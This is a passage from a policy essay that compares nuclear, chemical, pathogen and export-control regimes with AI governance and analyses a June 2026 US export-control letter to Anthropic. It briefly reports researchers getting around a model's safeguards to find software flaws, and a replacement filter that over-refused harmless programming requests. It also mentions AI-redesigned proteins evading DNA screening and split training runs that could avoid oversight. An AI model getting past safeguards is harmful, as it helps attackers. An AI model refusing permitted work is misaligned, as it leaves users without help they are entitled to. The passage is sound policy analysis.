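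The operator then keeps accounts much as a bank does. For each part of the plant, it calculates

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

The answer should be zero, but it rarely is in plants that handle powders and liquids, because measurements are imprecise and some material stays in the pipes. Suppose a plant processes 800 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent. Its accounts alone could not distinguish the theft of 8 kilograms from a measurement error. Inspectors therefore also use seals, cameras and samples, and make some visits at short notice.

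The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of plutonium as eight kilograms, the approximate amount at which it can no longer exclude the possibility that someone could build a nuclear explosive. For each nuclear material, the agency's glossary gives both a significant quantity and an estimate of how long a state would need to turn the material into metal weapon parts.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
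|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or uranium-233 | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks in unirradiated compounds; 1–3 months in irradiated fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 percent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | As for plutonium |
| Uranium below 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium, or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium | 3–12 months |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months |

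These times assume that the state has already built its factories and the other parts of the weapon, and they help determine how often inspectors visit. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, as it reminded Iran in a July 2025 letter (IAEA, 2025).

Even these numbers involve judgement. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an earlier argument from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about one-eighth as large, or 1 kilogram for plutonium. But inspectors can weigh the material and compare it with either figure. They spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2025, at over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

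The system has failed in several ways. Before 1991 Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited the sites it had declared. The inspectors checked whether Iraq's declarations were correct but had little power to find out whether they were complete. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which widens inspectors' access, but states can decline to sign it. North Korea left the NPT in 2003. As Rost points out, the treaty allows states to withdraw on 90 days' notice.

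The IAEA also can't punish anyone itself. Its board can refer a state to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action. The board found Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2025. It referred the case to the Council only in September 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. By then Israel and the United States had attacked Iranian nuclear sites, and inspectors had lost access to every key site except the Bushehr power plant.

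Before the attacks, Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. That contains about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. In November 2026, seventeen months later, the agency still could not verify where the uranium was, although its goal for a single significant quantity is one month. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) notes that this is a failure of verification, not evidence that Iran has diverted the material. Even an inspection regime with precise thresholds can fail when a state denies inspectors access.

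### Toxic chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not the chemical is listed in the treaty. Its three schedules, or lists, determine which chemicals governments must declare and which plants inspectors may visit. In the terms used earlier, the prohibition works like a legal standard and the schedules are rules.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with a history as weapons or a high potential for prohibited use, according to OPCW's *Science for Diplomats Annex on Chemicals with Functional Group Table* (2019). Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals with more industrial uses. OPCW's *Guide to Schedules* (2018) gives the example of sulfur mustard, a Schedule 1 weapon with related chemicals in Schedules 2 and 3.

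| Schedule | Example | Declaration | Routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sulfur mustard | New facilities declare at least 180 days before starting | All declared facilities |
| 2, part B | Thiodiglycol | Above 1 tonne a year | Above 10 tonnes a year |
| 3 | Thionyl chloride | Above 30 tonnes a year | Above 200 tonnes a year |

The notice period for new Schedule 1 facilities comes from OPCW (2020), the 30-tonne threshold from UK government guidance (2025), and the 200-tonne threshold from *Thresholds*, published by NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty.

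Thiodiglycol is a solvent for inks and dyes as well as a precursor of mustard gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires a government to declare an ink factory to the OPCW only if the factory used more than 1 tonne of thiodiglycol in any of the previous three calendar years, or expects to in the next. The declaration gives the owner, the address, the amounts and the purpose. The government must submit figures for the past year within 90 days of its end, and plans for the coming year at least 60 days before it begins. If the factory later adds to its plans, the government must declare the extra activity at least five days before it starts.

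Inspectors may enter a factory that uses more than 10 tonnes of thiodiglycol in a year. They first inspect a newly declared site at this level within a year, and after that make no more than two routine inspections in any calendar year. The government gets at least 48 hours' notice, and a visit lasts up to 96 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. Inspectors may examine records and take samples to check for undeclared chemicals. The rule covers use in the previous three years, so a factory that used 12 tonnes in 2024 and almost none after that would still be open to inspection throughout 2027. The factory also may not ship thiodiglycol to a country outside the treaty.

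Plants must file declarations once they reach a tenth of the level at which they can be inspected, according to guidance from the UK government (2025). Officials therefore know about a growing plant well before anyone has the right to inspect it. The same two-step design would suit AI, since a report costs a developer much less than an inspection.

Governments enforce the treaty against companies through national law. Australia, for example, enacted a system of permits, record-keeping and national inspectors (Australian Government, 1994). Officials can revoke a permit, but the statute also provides for review of their decisions. Fuller's eight requirements do not include this kind of protection.

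Enforcement against states is weaker. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared a large stockpile. The OPCW then set up a special team to resolve what DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, describes as gaps and inconsistencies in the declaration. OPCW investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons again, and in 2021 the other members suspended Syria's voting rights. Members can also request challenge inspections, which vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* describes as covering any location under a member's control. No member did so in the treaty's first quarter-century, probably because a request amounts to a public accusation.

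The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of controlled chemicals have also been slow to include new agents. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent from the Novichok family, which no schedule covered. Members added these agents to Schedule 1 in November 2019, decades after Soviet chemists had developed them. The convention's general prohibition still made the attack illegal, but factories had not been required to declare production of these agents.

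### Pathogens and synthetic DNA

Thresholds by weight don't work for pathogens, because a single vial of live bacteria can grow into any amount. The US select agent rules therefore cover possession of any quantity of a listed bacterium or virus, although they exempt small amounts of listed toxins. Congress greatly expanded the rules in 2002, after anthrax spores mailed to journalists and senators killed five people.

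A laboratory that wants to keep a listed agent must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Department of Agriculture. The laboratory names a responsible official and describes the agents, the rooms and the planned work. Inspectors visit before registration and may return unannounced. Registration lasts up to three years.

The FBI also checks everyone who will have access for disqualifications set by statute, such as a serious criminal record or links to terrorism. For the most dangerous agents, including Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium, the laboratory itself must assess each person's suitability and keep it under review. The laboratory needs approval before transferring an agent to another laboratory, and must immediately report any theft, loss or release. Officials can impose fines or withdraw the registration, and unregistered possession can bring up to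 five years in prison.

The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who worked with the bacterium legally. He died before any trial, and some scientists have doubted the evidence, but the case explains the emphasis on staff. But personnel checks can't prevent ordinary mistakes. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, had spent more than a decade shipping anthrax samples that it wrongly believed were dead. The laboratory was registered, but the rules did not apply to killed samples, and its tests did not reliably detect live spores.

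The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975 but does not provide for inspections. Members promise to exchange annual reports, but many fail to submit them. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official custodians, but it secretly expanded its own weapons programme. An anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

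Negotiators worked on an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention from 1995 until the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would miss real violations while exposing commercial and defence secrets. Violations would indeed be hard to detect, because the same fermenters can make vaccines or weapons, and staff can clean them before a visit. Inspections of AI companies would face a similar objection.

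Gene synthesis has weakened control over physical samples, because customers can order DNA by sending a sequence to a manufacturer. In 2018 Canadian researchers reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order fragments. Many manufacturers screen orders by comparing each sequence with a database of dangerous ones and checking who the customer is. If something looks wrong, they ask questions and may refuse the order.

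No general American law requires this screening. A federal framework issued in 2024 required researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen, the same method NIH had used in 1976. It was also due to lower the minimum length of sequence that companies must check from 200 DNA letters to 50 in October 2026. But in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The deadline passed without a replacement, so at the start of 2026 American screening depended largely on the manufacturers' own practice. British guidance is also voluntary, but the European Commission proposed binding duties in December 2025.

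Voluntary screening has serious gaps. In a test reported in 2024, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 filled the order. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft used AI tools to redesign dangerous proteins so that the sequences looked unfamiliar but the proteins might still work. Screening software, which compares orders with known sequences, missed many of them. Updated software caught most, but still missed about 3 percent of the variants the researchers considered most likely to function.

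### Export lists, encryption and hacking tools

Governments control software and technical knowledge mainly by restricting exports. In the United States, the Commerce Department publishes a control list that gives each item a code. For example, 3A090 covers certain advanced chips, with the 3 standing for electronics and the A for equipment. Other letters stand for materials, software and technology. An exporter finds the code for its product and checks whether shipments to the destination need a licence. If they do, and no exception applies, the exporter files an application with Commerce, and the State, Defense and Energy departments may also review it.

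Products that would otherwise need no licence may also require one because of the buyer or the intended use. The Commerce Department keeps a list of foreign organisations that exporters need permission to supply. Sharing controlled technical information with a foreign colleague inside the United States counts as an export too. The rules generally do not cover published information, which matters for any attempt to apply them to open-weight models.

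Serious violations of export controls can lead to prison. The Commerce Department can also put offenders on its Denied Persons List, which takes away some or all of their export privileges. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an assessment that the controls on AI chips had been "mostly successful", though smugglers have moved chips through third countries. The rules depend on knowing who uses a product after its sale, but they do not themselves provide a way to find out.

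Encryption was harder to control, because people can copy software at no cost. Until 1996 the State Department controlled strong encryption as a munition. That November, President Clinton moved commercial encryption products to the Commerce Department's control list, but the department still limited key length. Companies could export products with 40-bit keys fairly easily. To export products with 56-bit keys, they had to promise to develop a way for the authorities to recover the keys.

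An *n*-bit key has 2*ⁿ* possible values, so every extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. In January 1997 a student, Ian Goldberg, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with a network of university computers. A 56-bit key would have taken those computers 65,536 times as long, or about 26 years. But in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found one in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. Within two years, a numerical limit on key length had stopped separating weak encryption from strong.

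Foreign companies were also selling products without these limits. A 1999 George Washington University survey counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. Supporters of PGP, a free encryption program, printed its source code in books, which they could legally export, and scanned the pages in Europe. A federal appeals panel held in 1999 that source code was protected speech, although the full court later withdrew that opinion.

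In January 2000 the Commerce Department dropped most of its limits on encryption exports. It allowed exports of mass-market products with keys of any length after a single technical review, and exports of published source code after a notice to the government. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still force many browsers and websites to use the weak keys once made for export. The controls had probably slowed the spread of strong encryption, but they had also made ordinary users less secure.

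The next attempt was to control hacking tools. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about forty countries that agree on common export lists and apply them through their own laws. In December 2013, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments, its members added controls related to "intrusion software". They defined this roughly as software that evades detection or defeats protective measures to extract data or take over a program. The controls applied to systems that create, deliver or operate such software, and to the technology for developing it.

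When Commerce proposed an American version in May 2015, security researchers objected that it would cover much of their work. They routinely send foreign companies details of software flaws, along with code that proves the flaws are real. Under the proposal, they might have needed a licence first, and a company with foreign staff might have needed one to discuss an attack on its own network. Commerce received more than 260 comments, most of them critical, and withdrew the proposal. In December 2017 the Wassenaar countries exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. The United States issued its own rule in October 2021.

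The amendment based controls on the purpose of an exchange, because the technical content was often the same for attackers and defenders. Mythos posed the same problem in 2026 when it found flaws for companies to patch. Licensing has not stopped abuse, because it protects outsiders only if the officials who grant licences care about them. NSO Group, an Israeli company, sold its Pegasus spyware with Israeli government approval, and some of its customers used it against journalists.

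Applying export controls to an AI model raises further questions, which the June 2026 letter to Anthropic brought into the open.

### Chips and data centres

Specialised chips are the closest thing in AI to plutonium. Ansari gives three reasons to build controls around computing power. Large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and officials can count the operations that chips perform. Three companies, TSMC, Samsung and Intel, dominated the manufacture of advanced logic chips in 2023, so a register of chips could begin at a few factories.

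Chips would be easier to account for than plutonium in one respect. The IAEA distinguishes plants that handle powders and liquids from sites where everything comes in identifiable units, such as fuel assemblies. Chips also come in such units, so an inspector could check serial numbers without measurement error. However, chips are not radioactive, so radiation detectors at borders cannot find smuggled ones.

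Counting chips also gives much less information than weighing plutonium. A bomb needs a certain amount of material, and a state has to remove that material from its declared use to build one. A data centre can train a dangerous model and then a weather model on the same chips, so an inspector who found every chip in place would still need to know what the chips had been doing. Ansari reports that classifiers can recognise AI training with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested them against operators who try to hide it. Meters inside chips would take between 18 months and four years to develop, then about four more years to become widespread.

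Developers can also avoid attention by splitting up the work. According to research that Ansari cites, a developer could in theory have hidden the training of BLOOM, an older language model, by dividing it into 58 runs of 10^22 operations each. Start-ups have also trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents. It is still unclear whether these methods can scale to frontier models.

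The comparison also weakens over time. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in 2040 as it is now, whereas better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. Thresholds in AI law that rely on computing power have the same problem. Once trained, a model is a set of files that can reach terabytes. That size may make theft easier to notice, but a thief doesn't need the chips used to train the model.

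Rost identifies a deeper difference. An inspector can count centrifuges without knowing how to design one, and traces of enriched uranium can reveal work that a state has hidden. By contrast, tests of an AI model can show that it has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one.

Chips therefore seem useful for finding large developers and slowing the spread of computing power, especially while so few companies make them, but regulators can't use them to identify which models are dangerous. For that, lawmakers would have to borrow more from laboratory regulation than from nuclear accounting, and combine registration and reporting with a prohibition broad enough to cover dangers that nobody has listed yet.

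| Control | Where governments use it | Does it carry over to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Laboratories with select agents | Yes, for frontier developers and large data centres, which are few. It would miss people who run copied models. |
| Personnel checks | FBI checks on laboratory staff | Yes, for employees who can copy model weights or switch off safeguards. |
| Declarations | Chemical plants' past and planned production | Yes, for planned training runs and for models in internal use, although outsiders would struggle to verify them. |
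| Incident reports | Theft, loss or release of a pathogen | Yes, for stolen weights and for models that act outside their permitted limits. |
| Counting a scarce material | IAEA accounts for uranium and plutonium | Only for chips. Model weights cost almost nothing to copy. |
| Recalling copies | Seizing or destroying a physical stock | No, once a developer has published the weights. A developer can still cut off access to a model on its own servers. |
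| Listing hazards in advance | Chemical schedules and pathogen lists | Only for known dangers. Developers discover many abilities after training, and tests can miss some. |

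## The export-control letter to Anthropic in June 2026

The United States first used export controls to restrict access to an AI model in June 2026. The Commerce Department did so in a private letter to Anthropic, ten days after President Trump signed an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models.

### From voluntary review to worldwide shutdown

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a review of new models. They had to create a classified process for measuring how well a model can attack computer systems, and set the threshold at which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could give the government access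 to a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and officials would help choose those partners.

The order's disclaimer states only that nothing "in this section" authorises mandatory licensing, and a later section preserves every department's existing legal powers. The order therefore didn't stop the Commerce Department from requiring a licence under another law.

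Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026). Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work.

Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), Amazon's chief executive reportedly passed the findings to the Treasury Secretary, and the government acted after a scramble of about 24 hours.

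The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, quotes from it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company it needed a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either model. He threatened civil and criminal penalties and gave no reason for the restriction. The restriction applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

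Anthropic objected the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the weakness as narrow and said that officials had offered only verbal evidence of it. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop new releases. But it said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

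On 26 June, after two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes at length. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos to the organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The first letter had been based entirely on nationality, which now no longer mattered inside an approved organisation. The annex covered more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The restrictions on Fable stayed in place, so the government had cleared Mythos first even though it had fewer safeguards, presumably because the government knew who would be using it.

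Also on 26 June, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but released them only to a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the government had asked for this and that OpenAI had told officials who the partners were. Citing Bloomberg, The Next Web (2026) reported that officials approved access customer by customer. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and said it shouldn't become the long-term default. OpenAI described the government's intervention as a request rather than an order, but it had just seen a competitor lose its two best models for two weeks.

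Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the controls, and the company restored access the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, also attributed the news to the company. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though the filter also refused harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic had promised the government early access to major new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official evaluators, and computing power for government tests. It was still coordinating with officials on which further partners could have Mythos, though it no longer needed a licence.

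### Whether using a model counts as an export

The letter of 12 June was an "is-informed" letter, like those the Commerce Department had sent over NVIDIA's chip sales. The department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issues these letters. They take effect at once, which avoids the delay of publishing a draft rule and inviting comments (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, BIS usually aims them at sales to particular Chinese buyers and often follows them with public restrictions. The June letter was new in covering every foreigner in the world.

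Early commentators had to guess which laws the letter relied on. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, later identified the two provisions the letter cited. The first is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The second is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

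Either provision could apply only if Anthropic's models counted as something export law controls. The law defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not specify which item. Rozenshtein thinks model weights would fit the definition best, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer sends a prompt. A control on weights alone would have affected only foreign employees with access to them, and the company might have needed some of those employees to fix the problem.

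The government also had to treat using a model as an export. Sharing controlled information with a foreigner inside the United States already counts as an export to that person's home country, but this "deemed export" requires a "release" of technology or source code. A Fable user gets answers but never sees the weights or the code.

In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies relied on these opinions, and all three were still on the bureau's website when the letter went out. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not in itself a release.

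The Commerce Department's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models this way. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, giving someone access to the model starts to look like a slow transfer of the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay answers that people can also reconstruct source code from object code (the version of a program that a computer runs), and the regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports. That is a good answer on the law as written, but it doesn't show that distillation is harmless.

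Rozenshtein also raised the possibility that a model's answers could be controlled technology if they helped someone build a tool for cyberattacks. Under this theory the government could restrict particular answers, and a ban on all foreign use would make sense only if Anthropic's filters couldn't block those answers. But the letter restricted the models and didn't mention particular answers.

Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026 and which would let BIS control remote access to items under its jurisdiction. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that BIS did not already have this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt about an existing power.

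Section 744.22(b) was also an odd choice, because the provision is about particular countries and the letter applied equally to a hospital in Canada and a ministry in Beijing. Mayer Brown does accept that a model with strong hacking abilities could interest foreign military intelligence.

No court ruled on whether the letter was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority under every statute the department might invoke. It also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great economic or political importance. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented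 Legion. A restriction that lasts less than three weeks will usually end before a court can decide whether it was lawful.

### The government's reasons

The administration's account differs sharply from Anthropic's. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both the company and the government had demonstrated the weakness. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that the weakness was serious enough to make Fable work as a cyber weapon, and that officials turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused their request to fix the model or withdraw it.

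If officials believed this, they had good reason to act quickly. Ordinary rulemaking would have been far too slow, since the Commerce Department took from 2015 to 2021 to settle its rule on hacking tools. Congress had not passed a law for stopping the release of a dangerous model, although several bills would create one, so the department could adapt an existing power or keep asking. It also eased the restrictions within two weeks and removed them within three, which a government trying to control the industry would be unlikely to do.

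Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government had assessed the risk itself and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body.

The dispute is largely about how much extra hacking ability the weakness gave anyone. Anthropic reported that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same software flaws that Amazon had reported Fable finding. Amazon's report also demonstrated how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the demonstration. If these results are right, the letter denied foreigners an ability they could already get from a Chinese company. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. But it also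 said that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, and Kessler offered the committee no findings to the contrary.

Even on the government's account, the restriction didn't match the danger very well. A weakness in Fable's safeguards would be as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one, but the letter left Americans free to use the model. An order to suspend Fable until Anthropic had repaired it would have made more sense, but export law is about foreigners, so the department restricted only them. The complete shutdown that followed may have been closer to what officials wanted, but it happened only because Anthropic couldn't tell its foreign users from its American ones.

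The reported weakness also doesn't explain why the letter covered Mythos, which the public could not use. Semafor reported a separate concern, that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, with close links to China. That would have been a more conventional reason for export controls, but nobody outside the talks could have learned it from the letter.

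Part of the difficulty was that nobody had agreed how serious a weakness must be before a government should step in. Anthropic has since started drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each way around a model's safeguards on how much ability an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack would still take, and how easily others could find the method. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would have scored low on ability gained. A government could write its own version of the scale into a rule, so that developers would know in advance which findings could make them lose permission to sell a model.

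### The letter against Fuller's requirements

The Stanford account of the rule of law allows particular orders as long as general rules guide them, so being addressed to one company does not by itself make the letter fail that standard. The letter still had problems under Fuller's eight requirements.

| Requirement | Did the letter meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| General | No | It covered one company and two models, and no published rule said which other models would get the same treatment. |
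| Public | No | The Commerce Department kept it private. Bloomberg published the text four days later. |
| Prospective | Yes | It threatened penalties only for later conduct, although Anthropic had released the models lawfully three days earlier. |
| Clear | Partly | Anthropic knew who needed a licence and how to apply. The letter did not say what would satisfy the department. |
| Consistent | Partly | Anthropic could obey it without breaking any other law, but BIS's own opinions said that remote use was not an export. |
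| Possible to obey | Yes, at great cost | Anthropic could comply only by cutting off everyone, including the Americans whom the letter left alone. |
| Stable | No | The department changed it after 14 days and withdrew it after 18. |
| Applied as written | Doubtful | The letter told Anthropic to apply for licences. Anthropic got its models back by negotiating exemptions and improving its safeguards. |

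The letter clearly met only two of the eight, and it met one of those only because Anthropic was willing to shut down its best products. A defender could reply that an emergency order is bound to be unstable and aimed at a particular company. A recall of contaminated cheese, for example, names one producer and ends when the danger has passed. But the cheese producer can look up the contamination limit beforehand, whereas Anthropic had no such limit to consult, and better drafting of the letter would not have changed that.

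Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS had identified the technical features that worried it, it could have published a more general control in category 0Y521, a temporary section of the control list for items that don't yet have their own entry. The control would have applied to every developer whose model had those features. It would also have taken longer, so at best it could have replaced the letter after the first few days.

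The procedural protections were missing as well. Anthropic had no hearing before an impartial body and no written evidence to answer, and the letter gave no reasons. Kessler told the House committee that is-informed letters don't need the approval of the other departments that review licence applications, and that this one had not gone through interagency review. Rasser proposes that emergency orders require independent validation and a written decision within 30 days, and lapse if the deadline is missed. The June restrictions lasted only 18 days, so his time limit would not have ended them sooner. The written decision would have mattered more, because Anthropic, other developers and the courts could have examined it.

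### Presidential regulation

The letter to Anthropic and the pressure on OpenAI both count as "presidential regulation" in the sense that Ramzanali and Lenhart borrow from Meyer and Sitaraman's *Presidential Regulation* (2025). The term fits the letter only loosely, because Lutnick signed it and relied on a statute Congress had passed. But it is easy to compare what happened with the usual criticisms of presidential regulation, which concern transparency, accountability and stability.

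The criticism about transparency holds up best. Anthropic was the first to tell the public about the letter. Members of Congress knew little more than the public did. When several of them wrote to the Commerce Department on 18 June, they had to rely on public accounts and conversations with experts to describe the department's action (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). OpenAI's case was even less transparent, because officials had asked for the limited release without issuing an order that outsiders could read or challenge.

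Accountability was weak but not absent. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from most standard agency procedures and from the usual form of court review, which probably explains why Legion focused on whether the department had any authority at all. But Lutnick put his name to the decision, and Kessler had to answer questions from both parties. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that major policy was increasingly being made through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler replied that he didn't think more regulation meant more national security.

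The argument that formal rules are more stable is less convincing. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", but ordinary regulation of AI exports has not lasted long either. The Biden administration published its AI Diffusion Rule, which put some model weights under export control, in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind it. Companies could at least read the rule and plan around it while it lasted. Changes of government probably affect stability more than the choice between a letter and a regulation does. This favours statute, because a new president can't repeal a statute alone.

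### How federal review has worked since June

Published documents show only part of how the government now reviews new models. The executive order classifies the testing process, but not the voluntary framework, and lets the NSA's director decide which models are covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined and provides no new money, and that the review will have gaps if major developers decline to take part. Anthropic's promises of 30 June and OpenAI's account of its limited release are also public, but they describe what the companies agreed to do rather than what officials require.

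The rest comes from press reports, which rely mostly on unnamed officials and people in the industry. A White House official told reporters on 3 August that the framework had been finished on time, according to The Next Web. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the threshold for covered models was classified along with the tests, although the order's wording leaves some doubt about the threshold. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the White House discussed the framework with companies on 4 August and that those present agreed to it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three sources who said that only participating companies would receive the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* later found that the administration still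 had not released the framework.

The tests are classified, and the White House had chosen to withhold the framework even though it is unclassified. There is a decent argument for keeping the tests secret, since a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, and a hostile government could learn which abilities worry the NSA. The argument is much weaker for the steps of the review or the criteria officials use to choose trusted partners. A small developer that wasn't invited to the White House cannot know whether its next model might be covered.

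Leicht worries that secrecy will lead to more secrecy, because intelligence agencies can argue that only they know enough to make decisions about AI. He also expects officials to delay some releases by taking longer over their tests, without ever refusing them. He thinks the government had already begun doing this informally when it stopped Anthropic from extending Project Glasswing to more partners and asked OpenAI to wait.

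The review is legally voluntary, but the threat of another letter gives companies reason to treat it as compulsory. When Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked what would make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Taking part gives developers little assurance that they will avoid a letter, because Anthropic had let the government test Fable's safeguards before release and received one anyway.

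In the autumn the administration moved back towards self-policing with the September accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a further step, a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials that Trump announced on 4 October. The force is to coordinate federal policy and report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027.

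The government's definition of a covered model seems to have a large gap, because it leaves out open models, which nobody can recall after release. People briefed on the August meetings told Axios, for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), that the definition applies only to closed-source models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a risk to national security. They also said that the framework didn't clearly define "state of the art".

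## Which developers and models the rules would cover

Officials apparently excluded open models from the federal framework. A legislature writing formal rules would also have to decide which models to cover, and would face several other decisions. It can attach duties to models with certain properties, to companies of a certain size, or to particular uses of AI. Most laws on frontier AI combine these approaches, and the details determine whether a given laboratory, start-up or hospital has any duties.

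### Regulating the model

The best argument for regulating the model itself is that the people who use it later can rarely detect or remove dangerous abilities it gained in training. This approach also puts most of the work of complying on a few developers, so a school or shop can use AI without first hiring a lawyer.

The hard part is saying which models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, considered a law that would apply to any model with dangerous abilities, and advised caution. Researchers still disagree about how to measure a tendency to deceive, for example, and such a law would give developers the same reason not to look that Anthropic saw in its old policy. Legislators have mostly relied on training compute instead, which is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training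 a model. A common estimate is

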